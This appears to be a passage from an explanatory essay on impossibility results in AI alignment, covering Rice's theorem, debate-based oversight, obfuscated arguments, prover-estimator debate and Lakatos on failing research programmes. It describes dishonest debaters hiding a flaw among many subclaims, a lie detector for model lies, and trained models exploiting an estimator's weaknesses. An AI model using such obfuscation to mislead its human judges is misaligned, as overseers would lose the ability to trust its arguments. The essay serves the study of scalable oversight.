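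Suppose a verifier could read any AI's code and always determine correctly whether the AI is aligned. Because a program can contain or reconstruct its own code, someone could write an AI that runs a copy of the verifier on itself. The AI would produce an unacceptable output if the verifier classifies it as aligned, and only acceptable outputs if the verifier classifies it as misaligned. The verifier is wrong in both cases, so no such verifier can exist.

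The impossibility argument applies only to a verifier that must give a definite answer for every system. No procedure can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop running, but a programmer can easily see that a program that adds ten numbers will stop. An engineer who wants to verify one system she designed herself doesn't need a verifier that can decide every case, and neither does someone who would accept "don't know" for the difficult ones.

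Melo and colleagues therefore suggest building AI systems out of parts with known properties. If each part has a property and the ways of combining parts preserve it, every system built this way has it too. For example, each layer of an ordinary feed-forward neural network does a fixed amount of computation, so a network with a finite number of layers always finishes.

For a network like this, with inputs of a fixed length, an engineer could in principle run the judge on every possible input, but this is rarely practical. An input of only 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, has 2<sup>100</sup> possible values, and checking a billion of them per second would take about 40 trillion years. Melo and colleagues propose an alternative that needs less computation: run the judge on each output as the system produces it, and substitute a safe default whenever the judge rejects an output. The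 combined system is aligned by construction, although it may give the default answer so often that it is useless.

This construction still requires a judge that correctly recognises acceptable behaviour, and nobody knows how to write one for an AI that acts in the world. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty. So the construction avoids Rice's theorem but leaves much of the alignment problem unsolved.

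It also becomes harder to apply when a model works in a loop, as AI agents do, because the loop might never end and give the judge a final output. Melo and colleagues would force such systems to stop after a limited number of steps. They claim that this lets someone determine in principle whether a system is aligned, not that it makes the system aligned. Even that requires a limit on input length, since nobody can check an infinite list of inputs one at a time.

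### What other impossibility results assume

Rice's theorem is one of dozens of results that *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) collects from mathematics, economics, control theory and AI safety. It sorts them into five groups by what makes the goal unreachable. The last column of the table below gives an example of how someone might avoid each kind of limit.

| Kind of limit | What nobody can do | A way around it |
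|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Decide a property such as alignment for every program | Build particular programs that come with a proof |
| Indistinguishability | Tell apart two causes that produce identical data | Collect a different kind of data |
| Induction | Find a learning method that beats all others when every possible problem is equally likely | Use what is known about the problems that actually arise |
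| Trade-offs | Get the best possible result on several conflicting measures at once | Accept less on one of them |
| Intractability | Find the answer with the memory and computing power available | Solve an easier special case, or accept an approximate answer |

An indistinguishability result could show that the lie detector cannot work by reading a model's internal activity alone. If that activity were exactly the same when the model lied as when it made an honest mistake, the detector could not separate the two, however many examples its builders collected. They would need other information, such as how the model answers the same question when it has no reason to lie.

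Brcic and Yampolskiy warn that some of the theorems are too specific to be widely useful or rest on unstated assumptions. Their list also includes unproven claims. They note that one of these, the claim that advanced AI can't be explained, treats an explanation as the same thing as a proof. They describe one argument that AI can't be controlled as less than rigorous and as applying under "degenerate conditions". Counting the entries in the list would therefore give a poor idea of how much of alignment is impossible.

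Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that the results about deduction rule out 100% guarantees of security. A group that has promised such a guarantee for arbitrary AI systems should give up that goal. If a group only wants to catch 99% of one model's lies, these results give it no reason to stop.

### A flaw that neither debater can find

Researchers more often find an obstacle to an agenda than a theorem that rules it out. One of the best-documented obstacles is in debate, a method that *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed for supervising AI on questions too hard for a person to judge directly. Two AI systems take turns making short statements, and a human decides which gave the most true and useful information. Developers train both systems to win.

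Suppose an AI has written a large piece of software and claims that it works. Its opponent says one function returns the wrong value. The first AI cites a library's documentation in defense, and the opponent replies that the company runs a different version of that library. A person can settle that last point in a minute without reading the rest of the code. Debate is meant to work this way in general, with an honest debater leading the judge through a huge argument to the one wrong step.

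*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes tests in which people played the debaters and argued about physics questions in front of less expert judges. Dishonest debaters found many ways to cheat, and the researchers changed the rules to stop most of them. For example, some debaters used ambiguous words and later changed the meaning, so the researchers let the opponent question a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate.

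They found no fix for what they called obfuscated arguments. Suppose a dishonest debater wants to defend a false claim, F. She picks a claim, A, that neither debater can settle, and asserts both that A is true and that A implies F. Since F is false, exactly one of these assertions is false, but neither debater knows which. She can split each of them again in the same way to get four claims, one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, only one of them false. Her opponent may know for other reasons that F is false, but he can only guess which of the 1,024 claims is false.

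Barnes and Christiano also give an example from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a very large published number. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody has found its factors. A dishonest debater could claim that it has no factors below some number X and none above X. Her opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false, but to say which, he would have to make progress on a problem nobody has solved. They thought a judge would probably see through this argument, but they couldn't find a way to distinguish the obfuscated physics arguments from honest ones.

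The judge can't reject every long argument without losing some true ones, because honest arguments can also have a thousand steps that must all be right. A dishonest opponent can say that such an argument contains a mistake he can't find. Whether a long argument is honest or dishonest, nearly every step the judge checks will be correct, so if he accepts all such arguments he will believe some false ones.

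The 2018 proposal had not run into this problem because its mathematical analysis assumed the debaters had unlimited computing power, so they could always find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano concluded that earlier hopes for debate had been too optimistic, but they didn't claim that it could never work. They wrote that judges could still trust arguments short enough to check, or "robust enough" to be wrong only if they contained many flaws. They also suggested looking for a restricted class of arguments whose mistakes debaters could reliably find.

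### Estimating where the flaw might be

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, 2024) made progress on the problem by changing what the opponent has to do. Under its rules, an honest debater needs only a manageable amount of computation, even against an opponent who uses vastly more. But the debaters have to write out their whole argument, so they lose the advantage of examining only a small part of it.

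Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, restored that advantage. Their two debaters have different jobs. Alice, the prover, has to defend an answer, and Bob, the estimator, has to say how likely her claims are to be true. A debate goes as follows:

1. Alice divides her main claim into a few subclaims.
2. Bob estimates the probability that each subclaim is true.
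3. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right.
4. The debaters repeat the process with that subclaim as the new main claim.
5. In the last round, the human judge decides whether the remaining claim is true.

Alice gains points when the next round, or the judge, shows that Bob was wrong in the direction she predicted, and loses points when he was wrong in the other direction. She also gets a small reward at the start if Bob thinks her answer is probably right.

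Obfuscation no longer gives a debater an advantage. Suppose Alice presents ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Nine times out of ten, Alice will pick a true subclaim, and Bob's estimate will be 10 percentage points too low. One time in ten, she will pick the false one, and his estimate will be 90 points too high. These errors cancel out, so on average she gains nothing by betting in either direction. Bob doesn't need to find the flaw as long as his probabilities are well calibrated.

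In a real debate, unlike in this example, Alice might know a little more about some subclaims than others. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob has one that takes limited extra computation and keeps her average gain from dishonesty close to zero. An honest Alice can do better because she knows which subclaims are true and can pick the one where Bob's estimate is furthest off.

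### The arguments that the new rules exclude

An honest Alice can still lose if her argument is too delicate. Suppose her main claim is true but depends on 100 subclaims that must all be true. Bob could say that exactly one of them is false and that he has no idea which. He then gives each subclaim a 99% chance of being true, which is only one percentage point too low, but his position as a whole implies that her main claim is certainly false. Whichever subclaim Alice points to, she will gain very little.

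Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be stable. They call an argument ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρ × ε probability of being wrong whenever each subclaim's answer has at most an ε probability of being wrong. In the example with 100 necessary subclaims, ρ is 100. They contrast this with a claim that most published studies support a drug. If two thirds of the studies support it, a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4.

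The protocol's guarantee rests on several further assumptions:

- Alice can find a stable argument for the truth and knows the correct answer to every subclaim in it.
- The human judge is right about the simple claims that reach the last round.
- Bob is about as capable as Alice. Irving wrote in a comment that a much stronger Alice could make arguments that Bob couldn't defend himself against.
- Each claim divides into only a few subclaims, because the limit that they prove on Bob's computation grows more than eightfold with each extra one.
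- Training leads the debaters to the strategies that the mathematics recommends.

Under these conditions, Alice learns to answer nearly all questions correctly, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that any particular answer is right. If no stable argument exists, a dishonest Alice still can't gain on average, but an honest Alice may be unable to win. To avoid accepting false arguments, the protocol rejects some true ones.

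Beth Barnes made this point in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a shorter account of the work. She admired the mathematics, but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She had always been most concerned about telling honest long arguments from dishonest ones, and she thought the protocol didn't solve her original examples. She also thought the honest debaters in her experiments might have used the wrong tactics, and could perhaps have built more stable arguments from independent lines of evidence. If so, some of the failures she saw in 2020 came from the debaters' tactics.

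Brown-Cohen and Irving had themselves written that they didn't know whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. The original theorem also contained a mistake. According to a footnote in the July 2026 version of the longer paper, an earlier preprint had defined stability wrongly, and three of the present authors found and corrected the error. Readers of a new theorem about what is possible or impossible should allow for mistakes like this until other people have checked it.

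The corrected theorem also doesn't show that ordinary training will produce honest debaters. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained models to play the prover-estimator game and found that the models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no useful information. This is evidence against the training methods they used, but one experiment can't show that all other methods would fail. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists a solution to obfuscated arguments as only one of several requirements, along with good human input and guarantees that the AI explores enough alternatives during training.

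### From an obstacle to a proven limit

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) simplified the method and proved how much it can achieve. In this version, Alice says which of her subclaims are true. If Bob can show that her conclusion is too sensitive to small mistakes, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, favoring those that matter most, and they continue with that one. Honesty is now each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and the guarantee covers every individual question that has a stable argument.

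Suppose Alice claims that about two thirds of 99 papers support her conclusion, and the debate is three levels deep. Each run has at least a 1 in 64 chance (1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4) of catching a false claim, so a few hundred runs would almost certainly expose it. Checking everything would mean examining 970,299 claims (99 × 99 × 99). But if Alice claims that only 50 of the 99 papers support her, a single bad paper among the 50 would overturn the majority, so Bob would have to check all 50.

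Li and colleagues then prove that no other protocol limited to asking people questions and looking at their answers can do fundamentally better on the same argument. If an argument has d levels and the sensitivity at each is at least ρ, any reliable protocol needs on the order of ρ<sup>d</sup> human judgments. This impossibility result confirms part of what Barnes and Christiano suspected in 2020, because it applies to long arguments that a single mistake could ruin.

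Li and colleagues note that their proof treats human judgment as a black box, so a protocol that uses knowledge of how that judgment works might escape it. In other areas of computer science, researchers have found much more powerful protocols by using knowledge of how the box works. Li and colleagues doubt that those techniques would carry over, since nobody can read the code of human judgment, but they leave open that some other assumption about it might help. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest a way around part of the problem. Debaters could give mathematical subclaims as formal proofs for a computer to check, and use debate only for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

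The 2020 obstacle came from a rule that made the opponent find the flaw, and debate could achieve its purpose without that rule. A researcher who treated the obstacle as final would have missed a solution for one class of arguments. The title of the 2025 paper, which Barnes called a bit misleading, could suggest that the whole problem was solved. For any other obstacle, it makes sense to ask which feature of the method causes it and whether the goal requires that feature.

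But debate is only one case, and people have written about it partly because someone made progress. Other obstacles may be impossible to overcome. The progress on debate also took about five years, which would have been too long for a group that expected transformative AI in three.

### When a record of failure is long enough

Many agendas that people consider hopeless have only years of disappointing results against them, with no theorem or clear obstacle. By the earlier calculation about problems of unknown difficulty, these results are weak evidence of impossibility unless the failed work covers most of the plausible range of difficulty. The philosopher Imre Lakatos reached a similarly cautious view around 1970 by studying the history of science.

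Lakatos described science as a competition between research programmes, each with a few central ideas that its members refuse to give up and many other assumptions that they are willing to change. A programme is progressive if those changes lead to new predictions and some of the predictions come true. It is degenerating if its members change it only to explain away each failure. The lie-detector group's programme would be degenerating if the group added a new exception each time the detector missed a lie. It would be progressive if the group used its theory to predict a kind of lie that nobody had tested, and the detector then caught it.

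Lakatos thought that a degenerating programme could recover. One of his examples was William Prout's 1815 proposal that the atomic weight of every element is a whole multiple of hydrogen's. Chlorine came out at about 35.5, and decades of careful purification didn't change that. About a century later, scientists discovered that chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom, with weights close to 35 and 37, which ordinary chemical methods can't separate. Prout's critics had measured accurately, but they had assumed that a chemically pure sample contains only one kind of atom.

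Lakatos concluded that a scientist can reasonably stay with a degenerating programme as long as she admits how badly it has been doing. His friend Paul Feyerabend replied that this advice is empty unless it comes with a time limit. If a programme can recover after twenty bad years, it might also recover after twenty-one, so any limit would be arbitrary, and without one the standard never requires anyone to leave. Lakatos answered that he was offering a way to judge programmes, not telling scientists which ones to join. He added that journals and funders could still refuse to support a programme with a bad enough record.

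Unlike Prout's followers, alignment researchers have a deadline, but the deadline is not evidence about whether an agenda would eventually work. Suppose a stalled agenda has a 2% chance of recovering in each year that people keep trying. Its chance of recovering is then about 10% within five years and about 64% within fifty. A researcher who has only five years might sensibly leave, but if she reports that the agenda can't work, she may needlessly drive away someone who has fifty.

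### What a claim of impossibility should include

Before relying on a claim that an agenda fails in principle, other researchers need to know exactly which goal is out of reach. The commenter who argued that people could never fully understand a neural network still wanted research on parts of networks to continue. Certainty about all possible systems can be impossible even when a useful level of reliability on one system is easy to reach.

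Other researchers also need to know the assumptions behind an impossibility argument, including any about how much computing power people have, what information they can use and how the systems they study are produced. Rice's theorem applies to a verifier that must handle every program, and the limit on debate applies to protocols that treat human judgment as a black box. If a critic doesn't state such conditions, other researchers can't tell whether their own projects meet them.

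Finally, a critic who claims that an agenda cannot work should say which similar projects the claim does not cover. The critic is often best able to work this out, having spent longer than anyone else studying why the original version fails. Barnes and Christiano named robust arguments as an exception in 2020, and later researchers found a partial solution among arguments of that kind.

| Claim | Goal that is out of reach | Main assumption | What escapes |
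|---|---|---|---|
| Rice's theorem applied to alignment | A verifier that is always right about every AI | The verifier must give a yes or no answer for any program | Systems built with a proof, and verifiers that may answer "don't know" |
| The limit on debate found by Li and colleagues | Reliably checking a highly sensitive argument with few human judgments | Protocols can only ask people questions and see their answers | Stable arguments, formal proofs that a computer can check, and methods that know more about human judgment |
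| An invented claim about the lie detector | Telling lies from honest mistakes by reading one layer of a particular model | That layer's activity is identical in both cases | Detectors that read other layers or compare answers to several questions |

If the group that built the lie detector published the last of these claims with good evidence, the university researcher should drop any plan to read only that layer of that model. If she had instead planned to compare the model's answers to several related questions, she could carry on.
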